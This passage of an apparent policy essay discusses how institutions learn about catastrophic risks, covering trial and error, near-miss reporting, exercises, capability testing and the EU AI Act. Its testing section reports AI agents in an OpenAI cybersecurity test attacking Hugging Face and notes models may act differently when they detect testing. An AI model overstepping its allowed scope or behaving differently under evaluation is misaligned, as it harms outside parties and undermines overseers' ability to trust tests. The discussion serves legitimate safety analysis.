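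However, an institution that cannot tolerate errors may still be unable to foresee them. The danger of errors is a reason to look for alternatives to trial and error, but it is not evidence that trying to anticipate errors will work.

### Why a quiet record proves little

People often defend a dangerous activity by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened yet. We can calculate how strong this evidence is. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since a higher rate would make such a record even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*.

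Thirty years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly risks above roughly 10 per cent. Showing that the risk is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such years, and meeting the one-in-5,000 standard takes 15,000. Pooling the records of many laboratories does not solve this problem. If 1,000 laboratories each work for three years without a dangerous escape, their record rules out only rates above one escape per 1,000 laboratory-years, so together they could still have one escape a year.

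No non-state group is known to have set off a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since 1945. Taken alone, this record is compatible with a 3.6 per cent chance of such an explosion each year, which would make one 84 per cent likely in the next 50 years. The scarcity of fissile material and the difficulty of stealing it are good reasons to think the true figure is far lower, and the absence of explosions adds only a little evidence.

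The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same. If a technique became available to ten times as many people last year, the quiet decades before that provide little evidence about the current risk. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Existential Risk*. Natural hazards such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts appear very unlikely to cause human extinction within a century, but humanity has no record of surviving the new threats it is creating, so its long history is no reason for confidence about them.

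Catastrophes that would leave no survivors raise a further problem, because people can only look back on a history that humanity survived. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that estimates based on the historical record understate the probability of such catastrophes. On the strictest version of this view, survival is no evidence of safety, because survivors would observe it however dangerous the world had been.

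The philosopher Teruji Thomas, among others, denies that there is such a bias. To see the objection, imagine a prisoner whose captors make him play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to hold one bullet or five. If he survives, he should think it five times as likely that there was one. Although he could never have observed his own death, his survival is still informative because it was more probable with one bullet. A defender of the shadow can reply that the prisoner existed before the trigger was pulled, whereas nobody existed before the catastrophes that might have prevented humans from evolving.

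That reply is somewhat persuasive for the distant past, but much less so for technologies that appeared within living memory. The dispute also matters little for disasters that most people would survive. An event that met Bostrom's threshold for devastation by killing 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent to record it. For most decisions that institutions face, the shortness of the record is a much bigger problem than the fact that only survivors can read it.

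### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding safety in advance was dangerous. He defended this position in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. He argued that if people may do nothing until they know how it will turn out, they can do nothing new. Science advances by rejecting theories that fail, and democracies by removing governments that fail, so a society that forbids error gives up its main way of learning.

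Wildavsky's first reason is that prediction fails. People can imagine far more harms than will happen, and nobody can tell in advance which will. Each wrong guess uses up money and attention that people will need for the danger nobody guessed. In *Risk and Safety*, he and Adam Wildavsky argue that anticipation works only if an institution knows what the harm will be, how probable it is and whether an effective remedy exists. They consider these demands large and often impossible to meet. The failed forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks support their view, at least on how hard it is to know a harm's probability.

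Forgoing trials also leaves old dangers in place, because fewer faults are found and corrected. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed a test that required proof of safety, and that early models of any machine are unreliable until use exposes their faults. He wanted people to compare nuclear power with the other energy sources available at a price they would pay, since refusing it also does harm, and the poor suffer most. Wildavsky and Wildavsky make the same point against the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay protection against serious or irreversible damage. They object that its supporters assume, without proving it, that the protection does less harm than the danger.

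In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argues that wealth and variety can substitute for foresight. A society with spare money, knowledge and organisation can deal with dangers it never predicted. This capacity to absorb a harm, recover and learn from it is called resilience. *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky's book, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes of similar strength, one in Los Angeles in 1971 and one in Managua in 1972. Managua, the poorer city, had far more deaths.

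Variety also protects, because a country that draws its electricity from several sources will still have some power if one source proves dangerous. Wildavsky feared that attempts to guard against everything would drive out small producers and concentrate decisions in large organisations, whose uniform response would probably be late and wrong. He also rejected the suggestion to "be conservative" as a last resort, because a proper risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it would be, and adding caution afterwards counts that severity twice.

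Much of this is persuasive for the cases he had in mind, but the argument from variety can reverse when each participant is able to cause enormous destruction. Suppose a country has ten independent power stations, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The country loses all its power only if all ten fail, which is almost impossible. If ten independent laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, one failure is enough, so the chance of a pandemic in a given year is nearly 10 per cent. Variety still helps in defence, for example by giving a country several kinds of vaccine to try, but it increases the danger when any one participant can ruin everyone.

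Wildavsky allowed for exceptions. In the letter on Three Mile Island, he accepted that leaving everything to resilience would overload it, and proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had looked set to dominate the energy industry. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) go further in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepting that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

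He does not deny that institutions can't rely on learning from mistakes when a mistake would be unrecoverable. But he would doubt that this is often the case, and would expect officials to see unrecoverable disasters in far too many places. That is a serious worry, because people can imagine a way for almost any new technology to end the world.

The sociologist Steve Fuller would reject the second premise altogether. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that humans are not powerful enough to make a weapon that could kill everyone, and that they can recover from the errors of ordinary scientific progress. He may be right about the weapon, but an institution can still think that a hundred million deaths are too many to accept for the sake of learning from a mistake, even if humanity would eventually recover.

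### Collingridge's dilemma

Wildavsky's approach also depends on being able to correct course once the harm is known. Collingridge doubted that people usually can. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observes that when a technology is young and easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

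His example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the dependence on oil. Today everyone knows about these problems, but roads, suburbs and whole industries have grown up around the car, so changing it means changing them as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* generalizes the point: people learn what a technology does by deploying it widely, which also makes it hard to control.

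Asymmetric destructive power makes the late stage worse. A government can reduce the harm from cars, although doing so is slow and expensive, but it cannot recall the copies of a published weapon recipe once it discovers the harm. In Collingridge's example, people also learned about the harm gradually, from smog and traffic that built up over years. With the most dangerous technologies, they might first learn about it from a catastrophe.

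Collingridge thought that people should mostly give up trying to predict and instead choose technologies that are easy to correct. The methods Genus and Stirling list include keeping options open, making systems less sensitive to error and managing how technologies become entrenched. A system of many small units leaves more choices than one that depends on a few enormous plants. This advice works well for electricity supply but needs more care with dangerous knowledge, because spreading such knowledge to many small users makes a decision irreversible.

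His advice favours starting with tight restrictions when release would be permanent, since a laboratory that withholds a method can still publish it later. Wildavsky's point about forgone trials applies here too, because delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a treatment. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when the possible harm is enormous and delaying the benefit would do little harm.

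Croy objects that nobody can follow Collingridge's advice without some ability to predict. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and people can't decide how much to spend without some idea of which errors are likely and how bad they would be. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any pollution to monitor. Croy argues that if people were completely ignorant, they would have no more reason to choose a correctable technology than any other.

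He concludes that most technologies lie between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Someone in 1990 could say much more about the likely effects of electric cars than someone in 1908 could about cars, because people had experience with similar machines. Genus and Stirling make the related point that knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even without detailed knowledge of the technology.

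This also weakens Wildavsky's objection that anticipation requires impossible foresight. A regulator knows that viruses can spread between people, that laboratories sometimes leak and that nobody can recall an infection once it is circulating widely. That knowledge is enough to justify special precautions for engineered viruses as a class, even if the regulator cannot predict which one will escape, from where or in what year. It is not enough to determine exactly how strict the precautions should be.

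### Which technologies meet the premises

Dynamite, rifles and the small commercial drones that Cronin expects terrorists to adopt do not meet the premises. They can kill many people, and institutions may be painfully slow to learn from the attacks, but each attack leaves institutions able to respond. Trying to foresee every misuse of such tools would have the drawbacks that Wildavsky described without the justification he accepted.

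Civil nuclear reactors are a harder case. Chernobyl shows that a society can survive a very bad accident, so reactors do not threaten civilisation in the way the argument requires. But a company or a national nuclear industry may not survive one, which is why the Berkeley group later added a nuclear power station to its study. An operator can sensibly treat a meltdown as an error it must never make, while the wider society goes on learning from smaller faults.

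The theft of enough fissile material for a bomb comes closer to ruling out learning from mistakes, because the first error could destroy the centre of a city. The material is so scarce that there would probably be some time to tighten controls before a second attack. Civilisation would most likely get its chance to learn, but no government should accept the loss of a city centre as the way to do so, so the safeguards have to work the first time.

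Biotechnology as a whole does not meet the premises. Most laboratory work involves nothing that could start an epidemic, and its accidents harm a few people at most. Even the 2007 Pirbright leak was an error that institutions could recover and learn from: foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, investigators matched the virus to a laboratory strain, and vets contained the outbreak by killing the animals on a few farms. A similar leak could violate all five conditions for learning if the virus killed many of the people it infected and spread easily among people with little immunity to it. The argument is strongest for work with such agents, and for instructions that would let others make them.

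Similarly, trial and error is suitable for some AI models but not others. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, users notice and the developer can change the model. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy that the developer can't change. This matters little if the model can do no great harm, but releasing one that helped novices make a pandemic agent would be as hard to reverse as publishing the method. The trial by Hong and colleagues left open how much models help novices in the laboratory.

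## Learning without waiting for a disaster

An institution that cannot risk a serious error can still learn from small errors and from its own tests and rehearsals. In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) looked for such methods in the American regulation of toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and global warming. They found a sensible set of strategies, which surprised them because they had begun by assuming that the United States had handled these risks badly. Regulators had not applied all of the strategies fully in any of the five cases.

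### Making errors survivable

Morone and Woodhouse advise regulators to create the conditions for trial and error when a technology lacks them. If a mistake could be severe, the regulator first limits the possible damage. If results would come too late to guide the next decision, the regulator tries several approaches at once. Woodhouse called this "sophisticated trial and error".

The procedure starts with protection against the worst case. A regulator can ban the most dangerous uses, contain their effects or interrupt the path from error to harm. While it knows little, it errs on the side of caution, for instance by making developers prove that a product is safe. It then tests the risks and monitors minor mishaps, setting priorities because it cannot study everything. As it learns more, it tightens or relaxes the original precautions.

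Recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, came closest to the full procedure. In the mid-1970s scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and start epidemics. Regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments, graded the rest by risk and required containment to match. Researchers then tested under controlled conditions the worst scenarios they could think of, concentrating on the bacterium that most laboratories used. The results were reassuring, and regulators relaxed the rules in stages.

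Morone and Woodhouse concede that this was the easiest of their cases, because researchers could both contain the hazard and test it. A nuclear meltdown can follow many courses, so even causing one deliberately in a remote place would teach engineers little about the others. Engineers can test parts of the problem. In the early 1950s, they feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they let water boil in small experimental reactors and found that the reactors stayed stable. But partial tests cannot show how a whole system fails. With engineered pathogens, a full test of the worst case might require somebody to make a pathogen that must not escape.

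Experience also can't easily confirm that the precautions are strict enough. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal for reactors. For a plant with 200 people living within a mile, the goal implied that the chance of an accident killing one of them should be at most one in 10,000 per year. An industry of 100 reactors would have to run for hundreds of years to show that it met the goal. Engineers can instead add up the probabilities of every sequence of faults they can think of, but the total leaves out any they miss. Morone and Woodhouse recommend such calculations for finding weak points but distrust them as proof of safety.

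One way to check the whole procedure is to ask which new finding justified each change in the rules. A regulator has stopped learning if it relaxes precautions only because nothing has happened yet.

### Organisations that seldom fail

The Berkeley researchers studied organisations that learn continually from small faults. One of their main findings was that these organisations build in redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, several people watch each landing from different positions, so one person's mistake rarely goes unnoticed. In busy periods, air traffic controllers gather behind a colleague's screen to look for conflicts he may have missed. Grid operators keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one large plant or line.

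Officers on an aircraft carrier follow strict rank in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing in quick succession, they defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews also reward people who report their own errors. In a story often told in this literature, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony on deck.

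An organisation learns from these practices about faults in its everyday work, but much less about events it has never experienced. The Berkeley group also chose organisations for their good records, so its early studies could not show which practices caused the success. Morone and Woodhouse doubt that air traffic control is a model for other technologies, because controllers have nearly complete information and can err in only a few ways.

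Redundant safeguards can also be less reliable than they seem. Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut, also disables both once in 1,000 demands, they both fail about once in 900, eleven times the rate if they failed independently. An organisation can look for shared causes by switching off one safeguard in a drill and checking whether the other still works. If error reports become rare while the work stays the same, that is also a reason for concern.

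### Near misses and samples of one

Even a well-run organisation may see the event it most fears once or never. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations try to learn from so little experience. They can record a single event in detail and have people with different interests interpret it. They can also study near misses and imagine how history might have gone otherwise. March and colleagues warn that neither method is sure to produce valid knowledge. A near collision between two aircraft, for example, is evidence both that flying is dangerous and that the safeguards work.

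How people classify a near miss can affect what they do next. In *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025) interviewed 103 managers at a European defence organisation about how they respond to near misses and accidents. They cite earlier research in which people were more likely to correct a fault when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened than when they saw it only as a disaster that did not happen.

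Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports. The FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this does not apply to crimes or accidents.

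Institutions can learn quickly from near misses because they are common. Suppose an air corridor has 20 near misses a year, and one collision for every 100 near misses. Collisions would then happen about once every five years, and it would take decades of crash data to tell whether a reform had halved the rate. A fall from 20 near misses a year to ten would be visible within a year or two. However, nobody knows the ratio of near misses to disasters for a catastrophe that has never happened.

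Voluntary reports cannot give reliable rates either, since a rise in reports may mean that danger has increased or that people are reporting more honestly. The most common failure happens after a report is made. Morone and Woodhouse recount that a fault like the one that triggered the Three Mile Island accident had appeared several years earlier at another reactor, Davis-Besse. The warning reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but was apparently lost among thousands of others. After the accident, the nuclear industry founded an institute to analyse and share such reports.

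In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in roughly the previous three years. Here too, the data existed, but the Federal Aviation Administration had not acted on the pattern. A reporting system should therefore publish how many warnings led to a change, as well as how many it received.

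### Rehearsing a catastrophe

Exercises let officials make mistakes in an invented crisis. Pilots already train for engine failure in simulators, and Morone and Woodhouse recommend exercises for other emergencies that leave no time for trial and error. They suggest that a president's immediate subordinates take part if the president will not.

In June 2001 former senior American officials simulated a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. The players soon ran short of vaccine and argued over who had the power to restrict travel. Later that year the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Dark Winter may have contributed to that decision, but the anthrax letters arrived between the exercise and the order, so nobody can say how much. Its organisers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, whereas a study in *Nature* that December used historical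 outbreaks to estimate between 3.5 and 6. An exercise can reveal that two agencies both think they are in charge, but the death toll it produces depends on its organisers' assumptions.

Clade X, a pandemic exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in May 2018, simulated the release of an engineered virus by a group that wanted to shrink the human population. The virus killed 150 million people by the end of the game. The organisers called for the ability to produce vaccines against a new pathogen within months. Companies did this for Covid-19 in 2020, but they built on years of earlier research. It is hard to trace any policy to the exercise, and the White House folded its separate directorate for pandemics into other offices the month it took place.

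Britain's failure to learn was clearer. Exercise Cygnus tested its plans for pandemic influenza in 2016, but most of the 22 lessons had not been fully implemented when Covid-19 arrived. The country's Covid inquiry recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and an action plan within six. These deadlines make it possible to check whether an exercise has changed anything or whether the next one finds the same faults. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far.

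### Testing defences and dangerous capabilities

In adversarial testing, an institution hires people to try to defeat its safeguards. The testers look for gaps an attacker would use, whereas an ordinary inspection mostly checks that staff follow the rules. A successful mock attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the testers may have had too little time or imagination, or the defenders may have cheated.

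At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium, guards defeated mock attackers in all four scenarios of a test in June 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The discrepancy led to an inquiry, and the Energy Department's inspector general found that some guards had seen the scenarios in advance. The site caught the problem because it had written down a prediction before the test.

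AI developers run capability tests to find out whether a model could help with dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. These tests can reveal a danger before anyone outside the company has used the model. But a low score may mean only that the testers gave the model poor instructions or too few tools. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A high score can also mislead if the answers were in the training data or if the test, like the written virology examination, omits the hardest practical steps.

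Testers can look for these errors by having a second team try to get better results from the model, and by including some tasks they know can be solved. They also have to contain the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later found that some of the test's tasks were impossible, which its developers had not intended.

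### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI investigated the incident and published its findings on 26 August. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate the key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. To study the agents' behaviour, it also brought in outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The researchers published a separate report the same day.

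METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about its limits. Three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and then to supply a fuller set. On the third visit they learned that they had misunderstood a recurring name in the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, so many and so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

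METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their text. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit they worried that their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. American air accident investigators have less reason to worry about this, because the National Transportation Safety Board has the legal power to demand evidence.

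The outside investigators' findings informed OpenAI's own report, and the company widened their access when they pointed out gaps. However, their remit excluded OpenAI's planned fixes and earlier incidents during training, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They therefore gave the public independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but not about whether the fixes would work. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

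METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Besides the Hugging Face incident, METR had already documented dozens of others across the major companies. A log would help show whether an investigation had worked, because a fault that has been fixed should not keep appearing in new entries.

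### Normal accidents and fantasy documents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, even under good management, in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next. Adding a safeguard may not help, because it is another part that can interact with the rest. Managers of such systems also face conflicting demands. Operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses.

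The carriers' shifting authority is a partial answer to this dilemma. But the political scientist Scott Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained the history of American nuclear weapons better than the high-reliability account did. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

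Sagan also shows how redundancy can create danger. In the 1960s American bombers circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that their crews could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 one crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, just as they would have expected in a Soviet attack. Sagan found that the armed forces often took close calls as proof that their safeguards worked, and that fear of blame kept people from reporting them.

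Sagan's critics can point out that no accidental nuclear war has happened. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that his group had never promised perfect safety. Both points are fair, but the close calls Sagan described, in which several safeguards failed, are better evidence of how well the safeguards worked than the absence of an accidental war.

Safeguards can also be in place but not work, so counting them doesn't show whether a plant is safe. Morone and Woodhouse list four that failed at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. The cooling unit was off to save money, the equipment for burning escaping gas was out for repair, the water spray was too weak, and the spare tank was already full.

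In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans of this kind "fantasy documents", because they reassure the public that an organisation can control a disaster when it has no realistic means of doing so. His examples include American plans for recovering from nuclear war and the oil industry's plans for a huge spill in Alaska. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge that was supposed to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service. Clarke argued that planners with no experience of a disaster borrow from one they know, and treat evacuating a country before a nuclear war like evacuating a coast before a hurricane.

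Exercises and capability tests, like written plans, can become rituals that allow a risky activity to continue. An unannounced drill is a good way to check whether this has happened. Inspectors can pick one promise in the plan, such as a team arriving within two hours, and ask the organisation to keep it that day.

### From one operator to thousands

Thousands of laboratories and software developers have no common commander who can stop work and make everyone report, as the captain of an aircraft carrier can. The least careful of them may account for most of the overall risk. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories each have a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous escape in a given year, and that better practices cut it to one in 10,000. If all of them adopt the practices, the expected number of escapes falls from one a year to one in ten years. Now suppose that 50 refuse, and that these were already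 careless, each with a one in 100 chance of an escape. Those 50 alone would cause an escape every two years on average, however well the other 950 behaved.

Aviation shows that competing organisations can learn from one another. But airlines need a licence to fly, lose money when people fear flying, and can report to a neutral body. Canada has created some of these conditions for laboratories by licensing those that handle dangerous pathogens and requiring them to report exposures. People who work without a licence, or who download an AI model and run it at home, are outside any such system.

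Hostile actors are a harder problem, and Morone and Woodhouse limit their book to unintentional harm. Attackers may study safety procedures and move to another target once defenders have closed a gap. They do not report their near misses, but their failed plots can teach some of the same lessons, as Aum Shinrikyo's did. Institutions can learn only from the plots that somebody discovers, so the cleverest plotters will be missing from the record. Publishing every weakness that an exercise reveals could also help the next attacker. Institutions may have to share some findings only with those who can fix the weaknesses, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that anyone has fixed them.

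Adversarial tests are best suited to preparing for deliberate attacks, because they assume an intelligent opponent. High-reliability practices are still useful to organisations an attacker might steal from or work for, but they depend on trust among colleagues. Rewarding honest error reports would not have exposed the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. A rule against handling the most dangerous stocks alone might have made the attack harder, because it does not depend on one person's honesty.

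## Building public bodies that can judge and decide in time

Near-miss reports, exercises and tests prevent disasters only if somebody with authority acts on the results. To find out where a public body is failing, we can divide its work into noticing a danger, assessing how serious it is, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. For each of these, we can ask who does it, with what authority, and how long it takes.

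The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the division is useful. In October 2018 one of these airliners crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, noticed the problem and sent airlines an emergency directive within nine days. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. Better monitoring would not have helped much, because the failure was in the FAA's decision not to use its power to ground the fleet earlier.

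When the functions follow one another, their times add up. Suppose a government takes one month to notice a danger, six to assess it, 24 to decide what to do and 12 to act, for a total of 43 months. Doubling the speed of assessment would save three months, while doubling the speed of decision would save 12. A reformer should therefore start by finding the slowest step.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

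In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that AI models could at first hardly produce a sensible line of code, but that four years later they were writing most of the code at major AI companies. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on the technology, took more than four years to take full effect for the most capable models.

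| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | – |
| National governments agree their position | December 2022 | 20 |
| The European Parliament agrees its position | June 2023 | 6 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | 6 |
| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 8 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 12 |
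| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 |

The longest single step was the 20 months that national governments took to agree among themselves. But the original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and few politicians were thinking about them until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then, lawmakers needed about a year to agree on rules and eight months to complete the formalities. Another two years passed before the Commission could enforce them, which made acting the slowest function for this danger.

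Companies needed the wait to learn what the duties meant in practice, and the code of practice that explained them came out in July 2025, two months late. The Commission also needed time to hire people who understood the models. A legislature could shorten the wait by giving a regulator power over the gravest cases on the first day and phasing in the rest. The EU did something similar by applying its outright bans on certain practices after six months, though penalties came later.

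Creating a power takes much longer than using one. The Commission can now demand information from developers, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission formal warnings. When the next danger appears, the EU will not have to start by proposing a new law. How fast it responds will depend on how willing the Commission is to use its powers, so the five years are a poor guide.

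### Deciding without a reliable forecast

The Commission did not foresee in April 2021 what it would most need to regulate. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), a study of American defence planning by a former navy secretary, argues that this is normal for governments. American law requires the Pentagon to produce a 20-year forecast every four years. Danzig quotes a military document that casts doubt on such forecasts by describing how a British strategist's view would have changed. In 1900 the enemy was France. By 1910 France was an ally and the enemy was Germany, and by 1920 Britain was in a naval race with the United States and Japan.

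Danzig supports efforts to improve foresight, but argues that long-term predictions will keep failing and that governments should plan for this. His main advice on decisions is that governments should speed up some and delay others, which shortens the period they have to predict. If a government carries out a decision in months, it doesn't need to know what the world will look like in ten years. It can also leave the choice of software until late in a long project and base it on what is available by then.

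Danzig's example of a slow decision is the American army's purchase of vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs in Iraq. All the main types of bomb were apparent by 2005, and from that summer until the spring of 2008 these bombs caused between 50 and 80 per cent of American deaths there. The Pentagon did not act on a request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. Some of the objections were reasonable, since the new vehicles were more likely to tip over, but settling them took more than two years. Danzig proposes a second, faster purchasing system that the defence secretary could use for urgent needs that nobody predicted.

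He applies the same reasoning to biological attack. Detectors that sample the air for a list of known pathogens may miss one that an attacker has modified, and lengthening the list does not solve the problem. A system that detects whether people are falling ill does not need a list. He also describes a Pentagon research programme that had shown it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.

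Danzig's evidence is mostly failed forecasts and bad purchases, which supports his claim that planners rely too much on prediction better than it supports his remedies. Deciding quickly is also dangerous when the decision can't be reversed, such as allowing a dangerous method to be published. His advice fits these technologies best if officials make protective, reversible decisions quickly and take longer to grant permissions they can't take back.

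In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), Danzig examines the risks of technologies that governments develop themselves. The United States seeks better technology than its rivals partly to deter attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Rivals tend to copy new technology soon after it appears, and may spend less on safety. As more countries run complex systems that affect one another, accidents and sabotage become more likely, so pursuing superiority can increase these dangers even as it deters attacks. Danzig thinks that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, and that keeping a human "in the loop" offers little protection and will offer less over time.

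Danzig concludes that the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates, and should prepare for that as seriously as it prepares for attack. Designers should make systems easier to restore after a failure before the country comes to depend on them. He warns that today's insecure computer networks show how expensive it is to add control later, which is the point Collingridge makes about the car. Danzig wants the United States to stop treating its technological lead as a substitute for safety. He does not ask it to give up that lead, which answers the objection that falling behind a hostile state could be worse than any accident.

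His recent work on AI and computer security emphasizes speed more. AI helps both attackers and defenders by automating the search for software flaws. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he calls the advantage of moving first "significant but perishable". A government with early access to a new model can repair its systems before others learn to attack them, but only until rivals catch up. He wants more technical expertise at senior levels and closer ties with AI companies. Military officers now tend to spend two or three years at Cyber Command, the American headquarters for computer warfare, before returning to their main careers.

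Danzig also warns against waiting for a perfect solution. In the 1990s, when he was pushing to vaccinate troops against anthrax, some officers wanted to wait for a vaccine against every possible biological threat. The biologist Joshua Lederberg told them this was a fantasy.

This work is in some tension with *Technology Roulette*, in which Danzig warned in 2018 about dangerous interactions. Using a head start to repair software makes everyone safer, but he also sees an advantage in planting hidden means of attack in opponents' systems as a deterrent, which adds to those interactions. He acknowledges that if an AI system launched a cyberattack, the victim might be unable to tell whether it was deliberate. The recommendations in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) avoid this problem because they concentrate on war games, government expertise and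 stronger critical infrastructure.

### Bodies that assess technology

Governments have tried several ways to get the expertise Danzig asks for. The four bodies and procedures below differ in how fast they work and how close they are to the technology, but none can order anyone to stop.

| | Task | Staff | Powers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95 | Advise Congress on the effects of technology | Under 200, plus outside panels | Advice only | About 750 studies |
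| Assessment under the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Assess catastrophic risks over 30 years | No permanent body; RAND did the first study | Report to Congress | First report in 2024, about ten months late |
| UK AI Security Institute, since 2023 | Test advanced AI models and research their risks | More than 100 technical staff | None over companies, which grant access voluntarily | Tests before release; flaws found in safeguards |
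| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since 2023 under an earlier name | Test models for security risks and develop standards | Small team in the federal standards agency | None over companies, which grant access voluntarily | Tests before release; studies of Chinese models |

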